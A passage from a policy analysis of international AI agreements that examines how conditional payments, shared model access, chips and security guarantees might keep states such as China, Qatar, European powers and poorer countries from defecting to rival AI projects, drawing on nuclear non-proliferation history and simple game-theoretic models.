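The agreement first needs a rule precise enough to check, such as a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power. "Do not support a rival" is too vague to apply. For a country like Kazakhstan, the rule would also have to specify which contracts for minerals, electricity or data centres count as support. The US State Department's warning against "substantively engaging" in competing initiatives leaves it unclear what governments may do.

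Someone then has to check that the recipient is staying out of rival projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and running whistleblower programmes. The payer releases an instalment after each satisfactory check and ends the payments if the recipient commits a breach.

Instalments work better than an upfront lump sum. In the introduction's example, a state gains 6 from a shared project and 10 from helping a rival. Over five years, that is 1.2 a year for staying and 2 a year for leaving. If the payer hands over 5 at the start, the state does best by taking the money and helping the rival anyway. If the payer splits the same 5 into instalments of 1, released at the end of each year the state stays, the state gets 2.2 a year for staying and 2 for leaving.

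This assumes that inspectors catch every breach. Suppose instead that they have only an even chance each year of catching secret help for the rival, and that payments stop for good once they do. The state's best plan is then to comply for three years and cheat in the last two, when it has little future money to lose. The payer can prevent this by raising the final instalment from 1 to just over 1.6. Alternatively, the state could put down a deposit of just over 0.6 at the start, which it would lose if caught.

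Instalments also have to continue for as long as the state might be tempted to help a rival. If they end after the fifth year, the state has no payment left to lose by helping a rival in the sixth. If the rival raises its offer from 2 a year to 3, the smallest instalment that keeps the state in the agreement rises from 0.8 to 1.8.

### Trading benefits for restraint

Dennis and colleagues drew on Michel Justen's 2024 strategic case for such trades. Justen writes mainly about what the US government could offer, and sees two uses for it.

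One aim is to persuade states to join a coalition for safe AI development. The United States might, for example, give allies monitored access to its best private models if they agreed to stop AI weapons from spreading. The other aim is to protect the American lead so that American developers can slow down and work on safety. A competitor might receive AI tools that are useful mainly for defence in return for halting its riskiest projects and not stealing American models. Countries that supply essential parts, such as Taiwan, might receive money and protection.

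Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade a state to give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme. China, for instance, might fear that the United States would take full control of a powerful technology and then break its promises. It might therefore demand a veto over how the United States used its models, or a copy of the models themselves. Justen calls such concessions *power-sharing*, because they change the balance between the two countries. They are also much harder to take back than a yearly payment.

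*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition whose members make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in poorer regions. They would also work together to keep high-risk systems out of the hands of non-members, partly through controls on chip exports. The benefits would compensate members for following the rules, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them.

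An international body would set the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. To find violations, the body would send inspectors, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar condition from the start, letting a state import advanced chips only after an international agency has certified its regulation of frontier AI.

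O'Keefe recognises that a member might leave with chips and models it had already received, so he wants benefits that are useful to recipients but "robust to their defection". He doesn't claim to know how to design them. He compares AI chips to highly enriched uranium, but notes that the chips have far more harmless uses. Cutting a country off would therefore hurt its hospitals and businesses as well as any rival project. The threat would also be much weaker if China could supply the chips instead.

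### Money or access

The form of the payment affects how easily the payer can enforce the rule.

| What the recipient gets | Can the payer stop it? | Can the payer see how it is used? | What the recipient keeps after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash | Yes, from the next instalment | Hardly | Money already paid |
| A model on the payer's computers | Yes, almost at once | Yes | Whatever it built with the model |
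| A model that a licensed local company runs | Only if the company cooperates | Partly | Possibly the model |
| Chips | Only future deliveries | Only with special hardware or inspections | The chips |

Access to a hosted model is the easiest benefit to tie to conduct. The provider can limit how far users modify the model, watch for forbidden uses, and offer an older or slower version. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommended helping other countries get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing power. If that worked, the help would weaken a country's motive to start a rival project as well as reward it for staying out of one.

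But the threat of losing access depends on how much better the hosted model is than the best substitute, and a state that leaves to join a rival may get the rival's models. The threat grows once the recipient has rebuilt its public services around one provider. Suppose a hosted model is worth 3 units more to a country than the nearest alternative, and the country could at first switch without any further loss. If switching later means losing another 9 units, the country loses 12 in total when it loses access. The provider can then demand much more than the two sides originally agreed.

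*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a compromise in which a licensed organisation in each member country receives the model, adapts it and offers access to local users. This gives the country more control, but a government that decided to leave could seize its copy of the model.

Cash creates less dependence, but the payer can't easily tell whether it helped a rival. Even if the recipient spends the whole payment on schools, it may then be able to spend its own school budget on chips. Tying cash to the recipient's overall conduct, such as whether it hosts a forbidden training run, makes more sense than tracking how it spends the payment.

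A payer offering chips has strong leverage before delivery but little afterwards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that Washington use chips as leverage for deals with geopolitical "swing states". Frequent small deliveries would preserve more of the payer's leverage than one large shipment, and AI chips age quickly enough that a recipient would keep needing new ones.

### A pact without an enforcer

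No world government can force a leading state to keep paying. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether two states could keep a bargain going without such enforcement. Under the bargain, the state that is behind stops its research, and the leader shares some of its discoveries in return.

In each period of the model, either state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that hurts both. One discovery will be "transformative AI", but neither state can tell in advance which one. The state that reaches it first gains in every later period, and the other loses.

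Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between the two states stays the same. It does not share the last discovery, which wins the race. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the pact ends for good and both states go back to acting as they would have without it.

The numbers in one of Stafford and Trager's examples show what each side gets:

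- **Shared knowledge.** A discovery is worth 0.9 per period. The leader keeps all of that if nobody else has the discovery, and the two states get 0.45 each if both do. Sharing an old discovery therefore moves 0.45 per period from the leader to the laggard.
- **Research and accidents.** Research costs a state 1 per period, and the accidents it causes cost each state 0.25 on average. By stopping, the laggard saves itself 1.25 and the leader 0.25.
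- **Winning.** The winner of the race gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The pact guarantees that the leader wins.

Each period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one. The pact would therefore last 25 periods on average, which gives the laggard a long time to benefit.

### How far apart the two states can be

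In this example, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. If it is three or more ahead, the laggard is so unlikely to win that the leader would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". With other numbers, the pact can work over a wider range of leads.

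In the model, the effect occurs when discoveries are frequent, each one is unlikely to be transformative, the stakes of the final race are high, and ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable. High stakes make the leader willing to share in exchange for certainty. If the loser in the example lost only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader would refuse to share, whatever the size of the gap. If ordinary advances are too valuable, no gap produces the effect, because both states want to do their own research regardless.

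When ordinary advances are worth less, a state far behind may give up without any payment. If accidents would do enough harm, the leader may also share benefits with a state far behind just to keep it from causing one.

Paying the laggard in money, rather than by sharing technology, can fail because the gap grows while the laggard does no research. Suppose the leader will stop paying once it is five discoveries ahead, because the laggard can no longer compete. When the gap reaches four, the laggard sees that its payments are about to end and goes back to research while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at four, so the laggard would leave at three. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so they never make the deal. Money can still work if discoveries come slowly, and in some of Stafford and Trager's cases it works where sharing technology does not.

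Instalments therefore stop a recipient from taking the money and leaving, but they don't give the payer a reason to keep paying. Under the pact, the leader has a reason to keep sharing because the laggard can resume the race. Other transfers of technology can speed up the race by narrowing the lead, but this sharing does not, because the leader gives away only as much as it gains.

The pact can work even if the states have imperfect information. In one version of the model, the laggard can research in secret, and the pact still works if transformative AI is far off or accidents would do a lot of damage. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. The pact is less stable in this version because the laggard cannot tell whether a leader that shares nothing has had bad luck or is cheating.

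The model is less realistic in letting a laggard restart after 25 periods without research as if it had never paused. A real country's researchers would have left or fallen out of practice. The sharing also ends when the leader wins, so the pact cannot secure payments after victory, when a windfall clause would pay most.

Paying a country to stay out of rival projects suits one such as China better than one such as Kazakhstan, which could only help someone else win. Middle-sized powers might become credible competitors by pooling their resources. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners argued in November 2025 that such a group could still afford frontier training but that "the window is closing". If so, these states can bargain for more now than later.

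### The nuclear bargain

The closest real example is the trade of civilian nuclear technology for a promise not to build nuclear weapons. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed sharing the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded four years later, inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear science.

In 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the core of a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to new states. Countries without the weapons objected that this would permanently divide the world into two classes. Several were thought capable of building a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers needed their signatures. The final text of 1968 included Article IV, in which all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials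 and information for peaceful uses. Article III requires the states without weapons to accept IAEA inspections.

Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations, since the countries that mattered were close enough to a bomb to be worth paying and far enough away to accept. The historian Dane Swango, whose work they discuss, disputes that the treaty was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. But he also reports that many governments said they could not join without something in exchange.

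Almost every country joined the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Those four have nuclear weapons, as do the five states that the treaty allows to have them. In total, nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Iraq and Libya both ran secret weapons programmes while they were members. Many members had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons, such as the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, so civilian technology explains only part of their restraint.

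The help often came with few conditions. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme provides training, equipment and expert advice for medicine, farming and nuclear power, even to countries outside the NPT, such as Pakistan. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada could end its cooperation afterwards, but India kept the reactor and what it had learned. Most major suppliers then began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, though they made an exception for India in 2008.

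North Korea later received payments that were much closer to conditional instalments. Under a 1994 agreement it froze its plutonium production, with IAEA inspectors on site, in return for yearly shipments of fuel oil and the promise of two civilian reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its plutonium plant, left the NPT and, in 2006, tested a weapon. The reactors were years behind schedule and were never finished. The payments had delayed North Korea's weapons programme, but the inspections covered too little, and ending the oil shipments removed its remaining reason to comply.

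### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Stafford and Trager cite three studies, by Matthew Kroenig, Matthew Fuhrmann, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, as evidence that states that received nuclear help were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig studied "sensitive" assistance, which is directly useful for making a bomb, so his result is a poor guide to the effects of hospital equipment or reactor safety training. Fuhrmann studied civilian cooperation agreements, and Brown and Kaplow studied IAEA technical cooperation. Part of the pattern may also exist because governments that want a bomb have a good reason to ask for civilian help first.

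Fuhrmann also found that joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. Nuclear help could therefore make a bomb easier to build and also give a state a reason not to build one. Which effect was larger probably depended on what the supplier shared and whether it could withhold further help.

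The same distinction matters for AI, but it is harder to draw. A reactor for generating electricity is physically different from a bomb, and inspectors can track its fuel. A data centre that runs medical software can often run a rival's model too, and only records of chip use may show which it is doing.

### The objection from coercion

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object to the politics behind such trades. They write on behalf of what they call the Global Majority, roughly the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. In their view, "sharing" may conceal dependency, and talk of "benefits" seems to deny that the profits have "extractive roots". They argue that a US plan to strengthen its own position through benefit-sharing might widen access for a while but would further concentrate power in Washington and Beijing.

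Wiaterek and Snoeij point to earlier promises to share benefits. Countries that supplied genetic resources for medical research usually didn't get a fair share of the resulting products, including those for pandemics. Space exploration was supposed to benefit all humankind, but most countries still depend on the major space powers. Wiaterek and Snoeij want recipients to make demands instead of waiting for offers. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025 and might use that position to ask for frontier models and the means to build its own.

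Dennis and colleagues describe how a frontier state could coerce others by restricting trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offering to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Suppose a state would gain 10 by helping a rival project and 6 by staying in the shared one. An embargo that cuts the 10 to 5 gives the state reason to stay, but leaves it 4 worse off than before. A payment of 5 with no embargo would also give it reason to stay, but would leave it better off, with 11 in total. Chip controls such as those in O'Keefe's plan could therefore be called coercive even if they come with generous benefits.

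A fair agreement can also become coercive as the recipient comes to depend on it. Dennis and colleagues add that safety rules can entrench inequality even when they reduce danger, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. Monitoring devices in shared chips might prevent misuse but also limit how recipients can use the chips for their own purposes.

### A condition about safety instead of loyalty

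Eight months later, Wiaterek and Snoeij helped write a constructive reply, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025). It defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and a commitment not to spread dangerous capabilities.

Such a condition is easier to defend than a demand for loyalty. Preventing the spread of tools for making biological weapons also protects the recipient, whereas a ban on working with China mainly serves the United States. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, argues that binding rules on extreme risks will not win broad support unless access is part of the same bargain. That bargain would leave governments free to decide everything else, including their industrial strategy.

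But a safety condition would not necessarily prevent a rival project. It would be enough if the shared project is an agreement to limit dangerous AI, because a state that follows the safety rules is also staying out of rival projects that would undermine the agreement. If the shared project is instead a joint effort to lead the field, a state could obey every safety rule and still help a competitor overtake it. To prevent that, payers would also have to require states not to help competitors, which would raise the coercion objection again.

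Payers have the least to withhold under proposals that give recipients the most independence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommends public AI infrastructure with downloadable models and datasets in many languages, and patent pools that make important techniques easier to use. It also favours coalitions of countries with the same practical needs, whatever bloc they belong to. These measures would promote fairness more than they would strengthen a payer's influence.

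### What recipients would need

A recipient needs to know that the payer cannot invent a breach. The June 2026 order, which cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models without any breach on their part, gives governments reason to worry. An independent panel could decide whether a recipient had broken the rule, and the agreement could require the payer to give notice and allow time to correct a mistake before stopping anything that hospitals or power grids relied on. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, the network of think tanks that advises the G7, calls current access "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding rights of access, continuity clauses and jointly governed infrastructure.

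Recipients also need to be able to join the rival project if the payer wrongly cuts them off. In the five-year example, a yearly instalment of 0.8 is enough if the state fully trusts the payer. Suppose instead that the state sees a 10% chance each year that the payer will wrongly declare a breach and refuse that year's payment and all later ones. It would then need about 0.89 a year to stay if it could still join the rival afterwards, and about 1.09 if staying had left it unable to join. Letting recipients keep some research teams and computing power therefore makes it easier for them to leave, but also lets the payer pay them less to stay.

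Ukraine's experience shows the danger of permanently giving something up in return for a promise that has to last. In the 1990s it handed over the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory. In return it received reactor fuel, which Russia delivered in stages as the warheads left, and assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. The fuel arrived, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Justen suggests that in an AI agreement China could at first halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word.

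The agreement should also say when the restrictions end and what position each member will be in when they do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that most proposals to limit AI development expect the limits to end eventually. A state that had paused for ten years might then face competitors able to resume development at once. The leader would have some reason to treat that state fairly to protect its own reputation. But that reason holds mainly if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, which is uncertain.

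Finally, recipients are more likely to accept conditions they helped write. O'Keefe wants them "in the driver's seat" in choosing the benefits and well represented in designing the whole agreement. One country might want cash and another dedicated computing capacity. If recipients can choose only the benefits, however, the payer still decides what counts as a rival project, which is the term that restricts recipients most.

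## What it would take to keep different states and groups from leaving

How much it takes to keep a party in a shared project depends on what that party could do if it left. China could build a rival project alone, while middle powers would probably have to pool their resources. Poor states could only join somebody else's project, and groups inside a country can obstruct a project more easily than they can build one.

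### China

China is already close to the frontier. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models will stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China left an agreement, it would have a real chance of winning the race that followed.

Fear of that race might keep China in without any payment. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their study of hardware-enabled guarantees (devices on AI chips that let a country prove how it uses them), calculate when two powers would keep an agreement to limit AI. Keeping it is worth 1 to each of them. If one breaks it, both race, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The calculation uses three quantities:

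- U(W) is the value of winning the race.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Neither side gains by breaking the agreement if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for the value of winning and 10% for the chance of catastrophe. With those values, the agreement holds as long as the first side to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning. They think inspectors could detect a breach fast enough to keep that side's chance below 74%. The result depends heavily on how much each side values winning.

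| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | The agreement holds if the defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

If the danger is great enough, the agreement holds even when the defector is sure to win. This happens when P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), or one third if winning is worth 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their inequality.)

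Payments would change this calculation little. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to China, winning is worth 2, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and China has a 70% chance of winning if it breaks the agreement. Breaking it is then worth 1.26, so a payment would have to be worth 0.26, or about a quarter of the value of keeping the agreement. Measured only by China's economic output of roughly $20 trillion a year, that is more than $5 trillion a year. If China received the whole $264 billion that a windfall clause would raise at profits of 2% of gross world product, the chance of winning above which breaking the agreement is worthwhile would rise only from 55.6% to 56.3%. Better inspections could do far more. If they cut China's chance of winning after a breach from 70% to 55%, the agreement would hold without any payment.

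The United States might be harder to keep in an agreement than China. If it had an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 1.5, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, it would expect 1.08 from racing and 1 from an agreement. China, with a 20% chance of winning, would expect 0.27 from racing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging state could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. A windfall clause would instead send money from the leader's companies to everyone else.

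A state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0 in the model, the agreement becomes less stable, and the 74% limit falls to 68%. But if the winner has to provide that 0.3 out of its own prize, the limit rises to 90%, because winning is worth less. A pledge to share the prize could therefore protect the agreement, but only if a state that broke the agreement and won would still keep its pledge.

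### Whether money can buy security

China's main concern may be survival, which is hard to put a price on. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines what would happen if AI far beyond human ability gave its first owner a decisive military advantage. China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence, because the United States might be able to disable China's nuclear deterrent. China might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, despite the risk of war. A government willing to take that risk is unlikely to accept money to let the project continue, especially since the United States could later stop paying.

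Katzke and Futerman conclude that both powers would prefer mutual restraint if each could verify that the other was complying. Their argument depends on AI producing a sudden leap in military power. If AI instead improves gradually and spreads through many economies, other states can keep up, and more of the gains from leading are commercial. Payments could then compensate China for more of what it would give up.

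Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of security guarantee that could do what money cannot. A *balance-of-power guarantee* keeps either side from getting too far ahead, for example through limits on computing power, shared access to the best models, or a veto over new training runs. Under a *sovereignty guarantee*, the leader can keep advancing but must not threaten other states, for instance by developing defences that would make their nuclear weapons useless.

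The leader would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, because it could then keep most of the benefits of its lead. But nobody can list in advance every technology that might undermine nuclear deterrence, and checking for new ones could mean monitoring a country's entire research system. By the time such a technology appeared, the lagging state might be too weak to object, so China would have good reason to ask for a balance-of-power guarantee while it still has leverage.

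Some forms of status, such as a veto or a permanent seat on a governing council, are easier to grant because the payer gives up influence but no money. China's decision to found its own AI organisation and host it in Shanghai suggests that it wants to help set the rules as well as receive benefits. If China also wants to be first, no division of the profits can make both powers first.

### Middle powers

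Europe's plans give a rough idea of what independence is worth to middle powers. In November 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU was planning seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres), according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). She expected them to mobilise about €30 billion ($33 billion). Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion ($551 billion).

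These figures are plans and estimates, and Europe has been slower to spend. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a dispute between member states over the 2028–2034 budget has held up the gigafactories. An earlier programme had promised to mobilise €20 billion for them.

The payment needed to persuade a state or group to give up a project depends on the project's expected benefits minus its cost, not on the cost alone. If Europe expected benefits worth $40 billion from centres costing $33 billion, a payment of just over $7 billion would leave it better off without them, because it would also save the $33 billion. But the benefits include protection against losing access to foreign models, which became more valuable after the American government cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June. If the deal left Europe more dependent on American models,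 the payment would have to make up for that risk too.

Qatar has chosen to buy access to advanced chips under American supervision. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out an agreement for the US to authorise exports of up to 300,000 chips through 2028. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) Qatar's national AI company can receive up to 100,000 of them, and the rest are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The department will monitor who can access the chips, in person or remotely, and require checks on customers.

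The share for Qatar's national company would cost about $10 billion, including buildings and equipment, if prices matched those of the complex planned at Ekibastuz in Kazakhstan. That is less than a third of the cost of the EU's gigafactory plan, and Qatar has about three million people. Qatar can afford it, but it needs American permission to get the chips. A cash payment would therefore do little to keep Qatar in a shared project, but a threat to stop the next chip delivery might be effective. The department's announcement mentions security rules but no promise to stay out of Chinese projects.

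A middle power with enough chips could also undermine an agreement to limit AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a country that has not signed and acquires enough chips for a training run as large as the agreement allows. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so the paper recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice. Otherwise, a country that was far behind could catch up before members were free to respond.

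For middle powers that want independence, reliable access may be a better offer than money. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leading developer could irreversibly share a model with other countries' protected chips. The recipients could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. If the technology worked, Europe could keep using the model even if the US government changed its mind. But if Europe helped a rival, the leader could withhold only newer models.

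### Poor states and competing offers

Most poor states could add little to a frontier project, but they can choose which bloc to join. China has been recruiting them to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented as a response to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide. The organization's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

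On 16 July, 29 countries, including Laos and Pakistan, signed an agreement to establish a global AI co-operation body (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). Ten of them were African (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Togo, Sudan, Vietnam, Brunei and Iran signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

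By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was not yet fully operational. The ministry's account of the signing does not mention money, so what members have received to date is a seat and the prospect of help.

The American offer is more commercial. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to offer complete packages of AI technology for sale abroad, partly to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups on 16 November. American diplomats will offer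 these groups' packages to foreign governments, and the packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, for individual deals, opened for applications on 30 November.

The US Export-Import Bank, which launched an AI initiative in May, according to the law firm Pillsbury, could be one source of finance. Loans can help a country that expects to earn enough from AI to repay them, but they are much less useful to one without reliable electricity.

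The programme may also support sales that would have happened anyway. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the government to use the programme for foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue without help. Companies' interest is hard to judge. Officials said the 78 applications received exceeded expectations, but GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) notes that former Commerce officials had expected far more.

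The US government is also restricting chip sales. On the day the government named the 33 groups, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported a new rule on chips for data centres run by third parties. The rule restricts sales in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for sales in five others.

Competition between the United States and China can raise the payment needed to win a state's membership. Suppose a state would gain 3 from the American bloc and 4 from the Chinese one, and can join only one. If China pays nothing, the United States can win the state over with just over 1. If China is willing to pay up to 5, the Chinese bloc is worth up to 9 to the state, so the United States has to pay just over 6, which it will do only if it values the state's membership that highly. If the state can join both blocs, as Kazakhstan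 did, it gets 7 without any extra payment, and neither power gets exclusivity.

Bidding for many states at once would be expensive. An extra $100 million a year for each of the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable would cost $9.2 billion a year, about three times the one-off target for the UN's capacity fund. The two powers are unlikely to pay that much for states that can offer little electricity, few minerals and no advanced industry.

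If the United States and China joined the same project, they would have no reason to outbid each other, and poor states would lose much of their bargaining power. The project could then remain stable while paying them almost nothing. Their claim to a share would rest on fairness, which does not depend on what they could do for a rival. Dennis and colleagues put the number of people in extreme poverty at nearly 700 million. They consider basic digital infrastructure and applications for development safe enough to fund immediately, regardless of negotiations over more ambitious schemes.

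### Groups inside countries

A group with no chance of building a frontier model may still be able to delay one. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won 20 concessions from OpenAI because the company needed their cooperation to restructure. Voters can elect a government that leaves an international agreement, and residents can oppose the data centres or power lines that a project needs. A rival may benefit from the delay even if none of these groups supports it.

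A small group can gain a lot of bargaining power by obstructing a project. Suppose residents could delay a $10 billion data centre for a year, and the developer's cost of capital is 10% a year. The delay would cost the developer about $1 billion, so it could offer a town of 100,000 people up to about $10,000 each to avoid it. But paying only the towns that object would encourage others to object. A fixed payment to every town that hosts a data centre would avoid this, though it would cost more at first.

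Workers who lose their jobs would need far more than a general dividend. The $1,030 a year that each American might get from Sanders's proposed fund is about 2% of a $50,000 salary. If AI displaced ten million workers earning that salary, replacing their pay would cost $500 billion a year. Giving them the fund's entire $350 billion annual payout would help them more than equal payments to everyone, but it would still replace only 70% of their lost wages.

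Some people would object to the project for reasons other than money. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controls a superintelligent system could gain so much power at home that democratic checks would no longer work. People who fear this, or who think the project could end in disaster, would want public oversight or a slower project, and might regard a dividend as a bribe.

An agreement to limit AI would have different opponents: companies with a stake in frontier development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects them to work hard to meet the conditions for lifting the limits, whether or not AI has become safer. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $2.75 trillion in November. If limits cut that value by a third, their shareholders would lose more than $900 billion. No existing fund could compensate them, so governments would have to be willing to overrule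 them.

### How open models change the bargain

A country that loses access to a closed model can switch to an open one, and the closer open models are to the frontier, the less it loses. Suppose a country would lose 12 units of value by being a year behind, and the loss grows evenly over time. If the best open model is Chinese and three months behind the best closed one, a country without access to the closed model loses only 3 units. If the country avoids Chinese models and the best alternative is six months behind, it loses 6. The threat of losing access could be stronger in cybersecurity than in this example, because even a short delay may leave systems exposed to new attacks.

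A country that downloads an open model still needs chips to run it and depends on the developer to publish the next one, so the download does not replace a frontier project. For a shared project that leads the field, open models weaken the payer's threats, but they also make a rival's offer less attractive, since a country can use a Chinese model without joining a Chinese bloc.

Open models are a bigger problem for an agreement to limit AI. A state that broke the agreement could start from an open model close to the frontier instead of training one from scratch. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that a cap on computing power would not stop progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving. A group with modest resources might make an existing open model more capable without exceeding the cap. Paying the few states that can build large data centres would not prevent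 this.

### The money needed and the money available

The table compares some of the sums that governments want for AI with the money that the proposals in earlier sections could supply.

| | Purpose or source | Amount | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | European technological sovereignty | At least $551 billion | Estimate from November 2026 |
| Needed | Seven European gigafactories | About $33 billion | Planned, but delayed |
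| Needed | Up to 300,000 chips for Qatar | Tens of billions of dollars | Agreed in November 2026, for export through 2028 |
| Needed | UN fund for AI capacity | $3 billion | Target from February 2026, with no known pledges |
| Available | Windfall clause | Nothing | No leading company earns enough to owe a payment |
| Available | Windfall clause, if one company's revenue triples every year | $2 billion, $9 billion, then $330 billion | 2029, 2030 and 2031 |
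| Available | 1% levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | $1.1 billion a year | Possible now, but no government has adopted it |
| Available | 5% of the shares in both companies | $138 billion on paper | At November 2026 valuations |

Not all of the amounts needed are payments that would keep a state in a shared project, and Qatar and Europe expect to cover much of this spending themselves. But a windfall clause is unlikely to pay anything substantial until after Europe has settled its next long-term budget and Qatar has received its chips. By then, a government that has built data centres and trained engineers will have a better alternative to staying in the project, so the payment needed to keep it in may have risen.

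### Borrowing against a windfall

A fund could try to raise money now by selling investors a claim on future windfall payments. Suppose one company would owe $330 billion a year forever, starting in 2031. At a discount rate of 10%, those payments would be worth about $2.25 trillion in 2026 if they were certain. If investors saw a 10% chance of the windfall and a 73% chance that the company would then pay, they would value the claim at about $165 billion. With a 1% chance of the windfall, they would value it at about $16 billion.

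The larger sum would cover the European gigafactories five times over. But a company that expected to keep its promise would count it as a $225 billion cost and be much less willing to make it. Companies will sign a windfall clause more readily when a windfall seems unlikely, but a claim on that windfall is then worth little as payment.

Spending the proceeds immediately would also let recipients take the money and leave. If the fund instead invested $165 billion and paid out 5% a year, it would have about $8 billion annually for conditional payments to the whole world. Those payments could matter to many poor states but would mean little to a rich one like Qatar.

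A revenue levy would be a safer basis for borrowing because it would raise money before any windfall. At 5%, $1.1 billion a year would cover the interest on a $22 billion loan but not repay the principal. Lenders would want a government guarantee in case the companies failed or a legislature repealed the levy, and taxpayers would then carry that risk.

### Granting shares now

Shares would give recipients something valuable immediately. At November's valuations, a 1.2% stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would cover the cost of Europe's gigafactories, and a 20% stake would match von der Leyen's estimate of the cost of technological sovereignty. If either company later earned a windfall, the recipients would benefit without claiming a separate payment.

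Owning shares would not by itself keep a state in the agreement. Suppose a state held 0.5% of both companies, worth about $14 billion, and its help for a rival reduced the companies' value by a tenth. The state would lose only $1.4 billion. It would lose the whole $14 billion if a trust held the shares and cancelled them when the state broke the agreement.

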